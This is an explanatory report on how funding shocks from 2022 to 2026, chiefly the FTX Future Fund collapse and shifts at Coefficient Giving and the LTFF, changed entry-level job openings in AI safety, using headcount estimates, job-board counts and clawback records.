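# Funding shocks and entry-level jobs in AI safety, 2022 to 2026

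## How money becomes a first job in AI safety

People in AI safety work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study what happens inside models, test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep control of systems that may not do what their makers intend. Others work on policy, law and standards, or run the organisations that employ the researchers. The field is small, with perhaps 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Most of its money comes from a few philanthropists, AI companies and governments.

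Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of the philanthropic funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant-seekers, puts its AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, in 226 grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, about $35 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the dollars in the table, though some money appears in two rows.

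Coefficient Giving reports $351 million in funding for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Yet as late as March 2026, its chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). A change of plan at one organisation can therefore change the field's income by hundreds of millions of dollars within six months. How soon a newcomer notices depends on which channel the money goes through.

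### The channels

The most direct channel is a grant to an individual. From 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to independent researchers and new projects, many of them run by people just starting out. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average, enough to support one person for perhaps six months to a year. The fund's managers, most of whom had other jobs, decided which grants to make, as one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). The same manager says grants to individuals were among the kinds that were legally complex for the charity housing the fund.

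People paid directly by a grantmaker have no employer to cover a funding cut, so their income stops when the grant runs out. A slow decision can do as much damage as a refusal. Lundin notes that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a more secure job instead.

With a fellowship, the funder pays a programme, whose staff and mentors choose the fellows. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, according to Coefficient Giving, and admits 4–7% of applicants. A place lasts months, so if the programme loses money, current fellows will normally finish, and the cut will affect people who would have joined the next cohort.

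A job at a nonprofit depends on two decisions, often made many months apart. First a grantmaker sets the organisation's budget, then the organisation's managers decide whom to hire. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Grants tend to last for years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. Staff funded by a current grant are safe for a while, but a director who doubts it will be renewed will probably stop hiring well before the money runs out, and hiring a junior who needs a year of supervision is easy to put off.

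New funding can also be slow to create jobs. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, but a new institute still has to hire its staff. When a funder has too few people to investigate grants, millions of dollars can sit in an account for another year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

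University posts respond most slowly to funding changes. Professors or admissions committees choose the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who are paid from research grants or government studentships. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on academic research, made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Academic funding lasts for years, so a cut affects the next admissions round or the one after. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was $11 million over five years, and a British doctoral studentship usually lasts four.

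Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, pay their safety staff from revenue and investors' money. Executives decide how many people to employ, and team managers hire them. The jobs have no planned end date, so when money is tight, labs close vacancies at once but keep most of their current staff. Little of this money comes from philanthropy, so lab hiring can grow in a year when grants shrink. Labs also offer many of the jobs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counted 645 postings at AI labs and 440 at nonprofits over three years, although many of the lab roles were in information security.

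In government, ministers set the budget and officials hire under civil service conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000 and a selection process of a written application, a work test and four interviews. Appointment then depends on security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years. According to the institute's *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles, but not into other roles. Because of these steps, new staff start work months after the budget is set.

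Political decisions can reverse the flow faster. In February 2025 the Trump administration began looking for federal jobs to cut, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours saw more people searching its job board for roles in Washington, D.C. (*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025).

### Staff and openings

The number of people a field employs is a poor guide to how many it takes in. A field of 1,000 whose staff never leave and whose budget never grows has no openings at all. For ordinary jobs, leaving fellowships and individual grants aside, a rough formula is:

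early-career openings per year = (net growth in staff + departures replaced from outside) × early-career share

People move around within the field, so not every hire comes from outside it. Fortune (2026), citing data from the firm Zeki, reported that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. When a safety researcher makes that move, it fills a position at one lab but leaves a vacancy at another. The field needs a newcomer only when it grows or when someone leaves it altogether.

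The growth term uses two headcounts from Stephen McAleese's comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*: about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, one person's full-time work) in 2025. That is an increase of 700 over three years, or about 233 a year, on an average staff of 750.

Nobody has measured the other two terms for this field, so they are assumptions. The nearest evidence on departures covers whole companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of recent hires at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI had stayed (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that these figures measure retention after two years. At a constant annual rate, that means 11% to 18% leave each year. Many of them go to a rival lab, so the share leaving the field should be lower. The assumption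 here is that 10% of the field, or 75 people, leave each year and that employers replace them all.

The early-career share is even harder to estimate. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) found that only 6% of 69 roles open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026 were visibly open to beginners. This is a low estimate, because a role counted only if its title marked it as a beginner's job or its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. But 80,000 Hours found that junior roles (one to four years' experience) and mid-career roles together dominated its postings, so the early-career share could be near half. A working assumption of 30% falls between these estimates.

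The sum is then (233 + 75) × 0.30, or about 93 early-career openings a year across the whole field. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Staff leaving the field each year | 6% early-career | 30% early-career | 50% early-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 81 | 135 |
| 10% | 19 | 93 | 154 |
| 18% | 22 | 111 | 184 |

The highest figure is more than eleven times the lowest, and nearly all of that spread comes from the early-career share. Departures matter much less while the field is growing fast. The 93 also excludes fellowships such as MATS, where a single cohort has about as many places. But adding the two would be misleading, because many fellows later apply for the same jobs.

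The formula is more useful for showing how a funding shock affects newcomers before existing staff. With 1,100 staff, growth of 233 a year and 110 departures, there are about 103 early-career openings. If funding goes flat and employers only replace leavers, headcount stays the same but openings fall by two-thirds, to 33. If funding then shrinks enough for staff numbers to fall by 10% a year, employers can make the whole reduction by not replacing leavers, and openings reach zero without any dismissals.

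### How good the headcounts are

McAleese built both estimates by listing organisations and judging how many people at each worked on AI safety. For 2022 he used staff pages, conversations with employees, publication records and LinkedIn, and gave a range for each figure. The figures added up to 363, which he rounded to 400, with a range of 140 to 761. For 2025 he used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites himself, and described the final number for each as an intuitive guess. His total was roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

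The formula's central result of 93 openings a year assumes 400 people in 2022. The result rises to 115 with 140 people, the low end of the range, and falls to 62 with 761, the high end.

The two lists also cover somewhat different groups of people. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers, including about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independents and students. The 2025 tables have no row for independents, but they include 50 people at the European AI Office and campaign groups such as PauseAI. Some of the apparent growth in non-technical work therefore comes from a wider definition.

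The main objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that the 2025 figure counts only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics who do the same work under another name. Even the researcher's own centre, they said, had about 18 people rather than the 10 McAleese had counted. McAleese accepted the point about academics. In an earlier comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had written that the number of academics had probably grown faster than the number of people at new organisations. Another critic noticed that the recount had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the 2025 total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed part of that revision to a simpler model, which assumed that each organisation had been its present size since the year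 it was founded.

Some entries are too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the relevant questions. On balance, the total is still more likely too low than too high. If McAleese missed half the field in both years, every figure in the table above doubles. The correction for early-career people could be larger, since university groups consist largely of doctoral students and postdocs.

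### Timeline of funding events

- February 2022: the founders of the crypto exchange FTX launch the Future Fund, a grantmaker with AI safety among its causes.
- November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy and the Future Fund shuts down.
- April 2023: the UK government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute.
- December 2023: donors to the LTFF use up a $3.5 million matching offer from Open Philanthropy, according to *EA Funds organisational update*.
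- February 2025: the Trump administration starts looking for US federal jobs to cut.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving, in a year when its technical AI safety grants rise from $46 million to $157 million.
- 11 August 2026: the LTFF's managers announce its closure, and EA Funds opens the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million.
- August 2026: Coefficient Giving commits $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in one month, as much as in the whole of 2025.

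## What the counts of job postings show

The estimate of 93 early-career openings a year depends mostly on a guess about what share of the field's vacancies suit beginners. Job adverts are the closest thing to direct evidence on that share. They are also dated, so they could show whether openings rose or fell after funding changed. But the evidence on beginners is limited, and the dated counts of AI roles begin only in 2023, after the Future Fund collapsed.

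### The 80,000 Hours series

The longest run of figures comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Listings reached a monthly record in January 2025. They had climbed throughout 2023 and then levelled off, so they were probably already close to the 2024 average by the end of 2023. Someone looking for work in late 2024 may not have seen many more new adverts than a year earlier, despite the rise in the yearly average.

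Junior roles and mid-career roles (five to nine years' experience) grew most as the total rose, while entry-level roles stayed few. 80,000 Hours published this breakdown only as a chart. It advised people at entry level to build skills and credentials elsewhere before aiming for most of the roles on its job board.

The charity also acknowledges that its staff have become better at finding jobs over the years, which could raise the counts even if the number of openings did not grow. A rough test is to compare the AI counts with totals for the whole board, which 80,000 Hours (2025) published in a review of its work. These totals cover biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. The yearly AI figures in the table are the monthly averages multiplied by twelve.

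| Year | All vacancies on the board | AI-related roles | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | no count | – |
| 2021 | 3,212 | no count | – |
| 2022 | 4,317 | no count | – |
| 2023 | 5,210 | about 760 | 15% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | about 1,260 | 23% |

A general improvement in how well staff find jobs explains little of the increase in AI roles. Such an improvement should have made the whole board grow about as fast as its AI section. The board grew by 6% in 2024, with AI roles rising by about 500 and all other roles falling by about 220.

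A shift of attention towards AI could explain more. In 2023 the charity moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings, and listings that called for policy skills rose at about the same time. Staff who think AI policy is the most valuable career will probably look harder for AI policy jobs. Harder searching and extra hiring would both raise the counts, so the counts can't show how much each contributed.

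The way staff choose roles leaves other gaps. 80,000 Hours says its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, take suggestions from experts and the public, and normally spend less than a minute on a role at a familiar employer. They list only publicly advertised vacancies, and they expect to miss roles outside the US and UK, roles at large employers with too many adverts to sift, and roles at new organisations they have not heard of. Missing new organisations matters here because a funding boom helps to create them.

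The bigger obstacle is that the series has no AI count before 2023, so nobody can use it to measure how many jobs the Future Fund created or how many disappeared when it closed. The whole-board total rose by 34% in 2022 and 21% in 2023, but AI made up only about a seventh of the board in 2023, so the total could have risen even if AI roles fell steeply. Old email alerts might fill the gap. *An analysis of engineering jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board* used 15 months of saved alerts to count engineering roles, which took about eight hours.

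Even a complete count of job postings would miss most grants to individuals. A newcomer who asks a fund to pay for six months of research proposes their own project, so there is usually no vacancy to advertise.

### Three years of postings

The 2026 analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings from the same board, from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it calls for, and the analysis counted the tags. The research tag appeared on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21% and information security on 19%.

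The analyst also sorted employers by type, using simple rules such as whether the name contained "university". Besides postings at AI labs and nonprofits, the rules identified 386 at public institutions and 229 in academia. The other 1,954 postings, more than half of the total, fit none of these four groups, and many of their employers are small companies.

The published tables have no yearly totals, but the earlier averages allow an estimate. An average of 63 postings a month gives about 605 for the last nine and a half months of 2023, and 105 a month gives 1,260 for 2024. Subtracting both from 3,654 leaves about 1,790 postings for January 2025 to 9 March 2026, or roughly 125 a month. That may be slightly high, because listings rose during 2023 and the months after March were probably busier than the yearly average. If every AI posting of 2023 had come after 13 March, the rate from January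 2025 would be about 115 a month.

A difference in definitions could account for the apparent growth. The earlier series counts "AI-related" roles and the later one counts roles in AI safety and security, which may not cover the same jobs. If the later definition took in 10% more roles every month, the 2024 rate under that definition would be about 116, compared with about 112 since January 2025, and the growth would disappear.

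According to a footnote in the analysis, 80,000 Hours introduced a tag for strategy skills in mid-2024, and the 298 postings with that tag are 12.2% of all postings after 1 June 2024. This implies about 2,440 postings after that date and 1,210 before it. Within this single dataset, the monthly average therefore rose by 38%, from about 83 postings before June 2024 to 115 afterwards.

The 1,210 is also within the range estimated from the earlier series for the same months, which is 1,130 to 1,280 depending on how postings were spread across 2023. The two definitions are therefore probably similar. Subtracting seven months at 105 postings a month from the 2,440 leaves about 120 a month since January 2025. Postings therefore grew modestly after 2024, probably by between 3% and 23%, and much more slowly than during 2023.

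### More postings than the field has jobs

The board lists 120 AI roles a month, or over 1,400 a year, which is more than the field's estimated 1,100 staff in 2025. The formula for openings gave only 308 hires a year across all levels of experience.

Most of the gap probably comes from the sources counting different employers. The 3,654 postings came from 540 organisations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the same field as the headcount, found 489 full-time equivalents at 45 non-technical organisations. The job board also lists roles because of the skills people can learn in them. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, gives the example of getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. A headcount of AI safety staff would not normally include someone hired there.

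Moves between employers widen the gap further, because a count of adverts includes the vacancies they create and the formula leaves them out.

Some postings do not correspond to a single job. The analysis kept "expressions of interest" and probably a few volunteer positions. An employer may also advertise one job twice, or hire several people through one advert. The analyst could not check how often either happens but thought it unlikely to change the results much. That is plausible for the skill percentages, which would change only if repeated adverts differed from the rest. It is less plausible for the number of openings, because a call for fellows may lead to a hundred places and still count as one posting.

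*Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* gives a small example of the opposite problem, overcounting. In a hand count, the board's AI safety operations listings included nine "general applications" that did not seem to correspond to any position and eight roles that were really in information security.

### One day in June 2026

AIS Hiring Snapshot gave the lowest early-career share used with the formula, 6%. It collected every open role from the hiring systems of eight organisations, with no editor choosing among them, and classed 46% of the 69 roles as explicitly senior.

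AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) sorts roles by words in the job title, except for one test of two years' experience or less. "Intern", "fellow", "junior" and "graduate" mark an early-career role, and "senior", "lead", "manager" and "founding" mark a senior one. A plain "Research Engineer" goes into neither group.

Six per cent of 69 roles is about four. If one employer had opened five more internships that week, the share would have doubled to 12%. At least half of the eight employers had no such roles, but several employers were hardly hiring at all.

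AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 roles at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These three account for nearly three-quarters of the total. Two organisations have only two roles each. Redwood Research and GovAI, both well-known employers in the field, are missing because software could not read their vacancy pages.

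The roles with no clear level add more uncertainty than the small sample does. About 32 roles had senior titles and four were early-career, which leaves roughly 33, nearly half, unclassified. If employers would have accepted a beginner for all of them, the early-career share would be 54%. The snapshot alone is therefore consistent with almost the whole range of assumed early-career shares, from 6% to 50%, that produced such different estimates of yearly openings.

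Only 11 of the 69 adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. AIS Hiring Snapshot treats this as a high bar. But 80,000 Hours calls a role junior if it needs one to four years, and the median implies that at least six of the 11 roles fall within that limit. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two sources, since the job board shows many openings for people with a few years of experience and the snapshot shows few for people with almost none.

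AIS Hiring Snapshot found a nearly identical early-career share on Anthropic's job page and suggested that the pattern holds across the field. But most of Anthropic's roles are not safety work, so the match may reflect hiring at AI companies in general. Fast AI Jobs' *Entry-Level AI Startup Jobs in August 2026* (2026) found entry-level titles on 325 of 28,414 open roles at AI start-ups, or 1.1%. That test was stricter because it looked only at titles, but it gives no reason to think that AI safety employers are unusually closed to beginners.

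The total of 69 also depends on a narrow choice of employers. AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* listed 237 active roles, including one at xAI to build reinforcement-learning infrastructure and one at Scale AI to develop a data platform. Many people in the field would not call either role safety work.

### Why a snapshot differs from a monthly count

It is tempting to set 69 open roles beside 120 new ones a month and conclude that eight employers account for more than half the market. But a snapshot counts every role open on one day, including those that have been open for months, while the job board's series counts new adverts as they appear. The two quantities are linked by a simple relation:

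roles open at once = new roles per day × average number of days a role stays open

A specialist job board has published data on how long adverts stay up. Each day it collects adverts from 94 companies' own careers systems, and it keeps the records after the adverts disappear. The roles cover alignment, model evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and human data. Of 500 roles that had opened and closed, a quarter closed within 19 days, half closed within 46 days, and a quarter stayed up for more than 110 days.

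If the 69 roles in the snapshot stay open for 46 days on average, the eight organisations post about 46 new roles a month. If the average is 110 days, they post about 19. The true average is probably above 46 days, because a minority of very long vacancies pulls an average above the median. The data also leave out roles that are still open, many of which will stay open for a long time.

Nor does a closed advert always mean a hire. Employers sometimes withdraw a role, or move their careers page to a new system.

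How long roles stay open also affects who seems to be in demand. Suppose employers post ten junior and ten senior roles every month, and the junior roles close after 19 days and the senior ones after 110. On a typical day, about six junior and 36 senior roles would be open. Junior roles would make up 15% of a snapshot taken that day, although they were half of all new adverts.

Nobody has published closing times by seniority for this field. The median closing time varies widely by type of work, from 19 days for post-training to 41 for alignment and interpretability and 74 for human data. Senior roles probably take longer to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of published material on hiring, reports that experienced researchers and heads of operations are hard to find, while many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants.

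If other roles stay open twice as long as early-career ones, the 6% early-career share in the snapshot corresponds to 11% of new adverts. In the more extreme case, where other roles stay open for 110 days and early-career ones for 19, it corresponds to 26%. The formula's working assumption of a 30% early-career share is therefore high but not impossible, even without reclassifying the unmarked roles.

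A count taken on a single day is especially likely to miss fellowships. A programme that takes applications for one month twice a year is advertised for only a sixth of the year. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, far more than the number of entry-level jobs in any of these counts.

### Hiring without an advert

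All of these sources miss jobs that employers fill without advertising. According to both 80,000 Hours and AIS Hiring Snapshot, this probably happens most with senior posts. If so, adverts overstate the early-career share of hiring. But beginners also get unadvertised jobs, for example when a mentor hires a former fellow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections are the most promising route for generalists, whom research fellowships seldom admit. No published figure shows whether senior jobs are filled privately more often than early-career ones.

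The person who runs the specialist job board takes the 19-day median closing time for post-training jobs as a sign that employers already have candidates in mind when they advertise. That may be right, but a well-paid job with hundreds of strong applicants could close just as quickly, and closing times alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Data on hires are too sparse to correct the counts. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its board in 2024, when it listed 5,498 vacancies across all causes. It thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. Even if it is, most of the vacancies were either filled by people who found them elsewhere or left unfilled.

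80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported a later survey of 91 organisations, which traced about 181 new placements to the board. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the board. None of these figures separates AI safety jobs from jobs in other causes, or beginners from experienced staff.

### The missing count of early-career roles

No one has published a count of early-career AI safety postings by year, though the records needed to make one exist, because 80,000 Hours tags its roles by experience. Barnes has published such a count for biosecurity in 2025. Of the 287 roles posted that year, 32 were entry-level, 69 were junior and 12 were open to both groups. Together these make up 39% of the total, while the entry-level roles alone make up 11%.

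The biosecurity figure is the best available hint of what the AI figures might look like. It falls in the upper half of the 6% to 50% range, and roles for people with no experience at all are also scarce in biosecurity. But biosecurity has a different mix of employers, with no equivalent of the frontier labs, so the percentages may not carry over. The dataset behind the three-year analysis has been shared on request, and someone with access to the experience tags could probably produce the yearly AI count in a few days.

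Newer figures exist only for open roles. 80,000 Hours listed a combined 95 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in autumn 2026. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, had 17 and Constellation, a research centre in California, had 15. Three organisations from the June snapshot also have newer totals. Apollo Research had gone from 12 roles to 11, Epoch AI from five to nine, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for newcomers, from two to seven. The sources collect roles in different ways, so small changes mean little.

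The list does not divide these jobs by experience, but it has a separate entry for early-career US policy fellowships. It shows 26 open, some of them in biosecurity or nuclear security. This one group of fellowships, on one job board, had more than six times as many openings as the four early-career roles in the June snapshot.

Comparisons with earlier years will be harder because the board changed its rules in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that staff stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept entry-level and junior roles in those areas and slightly widened the criteria for them. The early-career share of the whole board will therefore tend to rise even if employers advertise no more junior jobs than before, so measuring any gain for beginners would require counting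 only AI roles.

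## The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The job-board counts start too late to cover the FTX Future Fund, but the fund published figures on its own grants. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a founder of the crypto exchange FTX. At its launch in late February 2022, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, within a year. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its progress update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of this, $20 million went to AI, $30 million to biosecurity, and $34 million to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

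### How the money went out

The fund tested two unusual ways of finding people to support. Its regranting programme gave more than 100 people ("regrantors") budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from which they could recommend grants. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund also held a three-week open call from 28 February, which drew more than 1,700 applications, and accepted 4% of them. Its staff made the remaining grants themselves.

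| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | AI only | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million | 6 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million | 3 |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million | 119 |

The 119 small grants, the ones most likely to go to a newcomer, came almost entirely from regrantors. They added up to about $2 million, less than 2% of the total. The 41 grants and investments of $500,000 or more made up 83%.

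Regranting could get money to a junior person very quickly. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm.

But people whom no regrantor knew had few ways to get funding from the Future Fund. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, and when a reader of the update asked for one, others replied that applicants would overwhelm anyone on it. Another reader, who followed both effective altruism and crypto, had first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the open call had closed. Staff had no plans for another call in the next few months.

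The fund's grantmaking slowed well before it failed. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, which implies that its commitments fell from about $38 million a month up to mid-June to about $11 million a month over the rest of the summer. The June update had already listed another $25 million in likely grants, which would account for nearly all of the increase after mid-June.

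Spending on AI may have held up better. McAleese, who also made the headcounts of the field, used the fund's grants database to estimate that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. He left out grants made after 1 August because he expected the bankruptcy to force many recipients to return them. Some of the increase from $20 million could be because he and the fund counted different grants as AI safety.

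### Which grants paid for junior people

The largest group of newcomers came through a grant of up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. That was at most $4,900 per student if every place was filled. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

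More than 30 further grants paid for training or career changes. They ranged from $1,450 to $175,000, depending on how long the work would last and how senior the person was. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500, slightly less than the average LTFF grant, for AI safety research.

If the summer course was full, these grants created roughly 120 to 150 places for newcomers within four months. The total is uncertain because some of the career grants were for biosecurity, and some may also be counted among the student grants. The total is more than the estimated 93 early-career jobs a year in the whole field, but most of the places lasted only a summer, so they added much less working time than those jobs.

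It is harder to tell how many junior posts the larger AI grants funded. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, so some of it probably paid for doctoral students. A $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists funded a researcher and a research assistant to work on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years. The assistant's job may have suited a beginner.

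Ought, a nonprofit, received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. That was a quarter of the fund's AI spending by June, but the number of beginners Ought employed is unknown. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers, and two research competitions received $80,000 for prizes. These grants probably created few if any openings.

Some figures for FTX's spending on AI are much higher because they include its investment in Anthropic. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of New York Times reporting from December 2022, put FTX's gifts, investments and promises to AI organisations at more than $530 million, of which $500 million went to Anthropic. The $500 million bought shares, and Anthropic kept the money when FTX failed. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Using $530 million as the size of the funding shock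 would greatly overstate it, because the grants that supported AI safety came to only about $32 million.

### November 2022

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). Reuters dates both events to 11 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

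People still waiting for promised grants now had no one to pay them. Reuters interviewed one of them, Korbinian Kettnaker (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). He had started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had awarded him $158,000 towards tuition of about £27,000 a year and an annual stipend of £18,000, but had not yet paid him.

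Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February, 82 days after the bankruptcy filing. Multi-year funding usually protects doctoral students from sudden cuts, but his funder collapsed before sending the first payment.

Grantees who had already been paid worried that they would have to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate may be able to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, here from mid-August 2022. An estate can also sue over money that an insolvent firm gave away in the two years before the filing, so earlier grants were also at risk. In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of the company's payments to return them by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused.

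Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. A lawyer said about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, but none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. Many planned to wait.

One grantee, who was trying to return more than $150,000, believed that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. That number is hard to reconcile with the fund's figures, which include only 119 grants under $50,000 by mid-June across all fields and types of recipient. The fund may have made many more small grants after June, or the students may have received FTX money through other organisations.

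### How the clawback claims ended

Organisations with other donors could return their grants without closing projects. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had not spent most of its $1.25 million grant and would set the full amount aside. By 2024 it had returned the money, less legal and administrative costs. In February 2023, the University of Toronto was preparing to repay a grant of US$492,119 (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research, returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings.

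Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed the LTFF, repaid the FTX estate $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX.

Some settlements protected people who had received FTX money indirectly. GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, had passed on a $1.5 million grant from FTX. In May 2024 it returned $625,000, half the grant minus costs, and the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the money. The Effective Ventures settlement also gave small recipients some reassurance. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes* pointed to a passage in it that described suing many of the smaller recipients as uneconomical.

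The best overall figures come from a 2024 report by an independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. Molly quotes it in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post about the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team. According to the examiner, FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers had decided that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered, but Molly knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

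The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, and it filed many lawsuits in the last few days. Fortune (2024) reported 23 on 8 November 2024 alone, against defendants including a hedge fund, a crypto exchange and political groups. White counts more than thirty within a few days in *Not just one bad apple*. These included claims over $1.2 million paid to SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, $680,000 paid to the Goodly Institute for AI decision-making tools, and $508,000 paid to the prediction market Manifold.

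Two organisations closer to AI safety also faced claims. The estate sued Nonlinear, a nonprofit, for $571,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024). It also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million in FTX grants before the collapse. A year earlier, the estate had asked the court for subpoenas to investigate $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, as crypto.news reported in *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*.

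All of these claims concerned organisations, and the sums were around half a million dollars or more. Most people with individual grants seem to have avoided them. Molly's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by November 2024 and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. The rules may differ outside the US. A grantee in New Zealand planned to wait out a six-year limit there, but thought a claim over one person's salary and expenses was unlikely.

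Fear of a clawback could still take money away from research. After the deadline, another grantee donated the full amount of their grant to global health and poverty charities. The estate recovered nothing from this person, and the money did not go to the work the Future Fund had chosen to support.

### Emergency support

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or community building for these causes. People could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, or if they had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Organisations that did not want to pay staff with money they might have to return could apply too.

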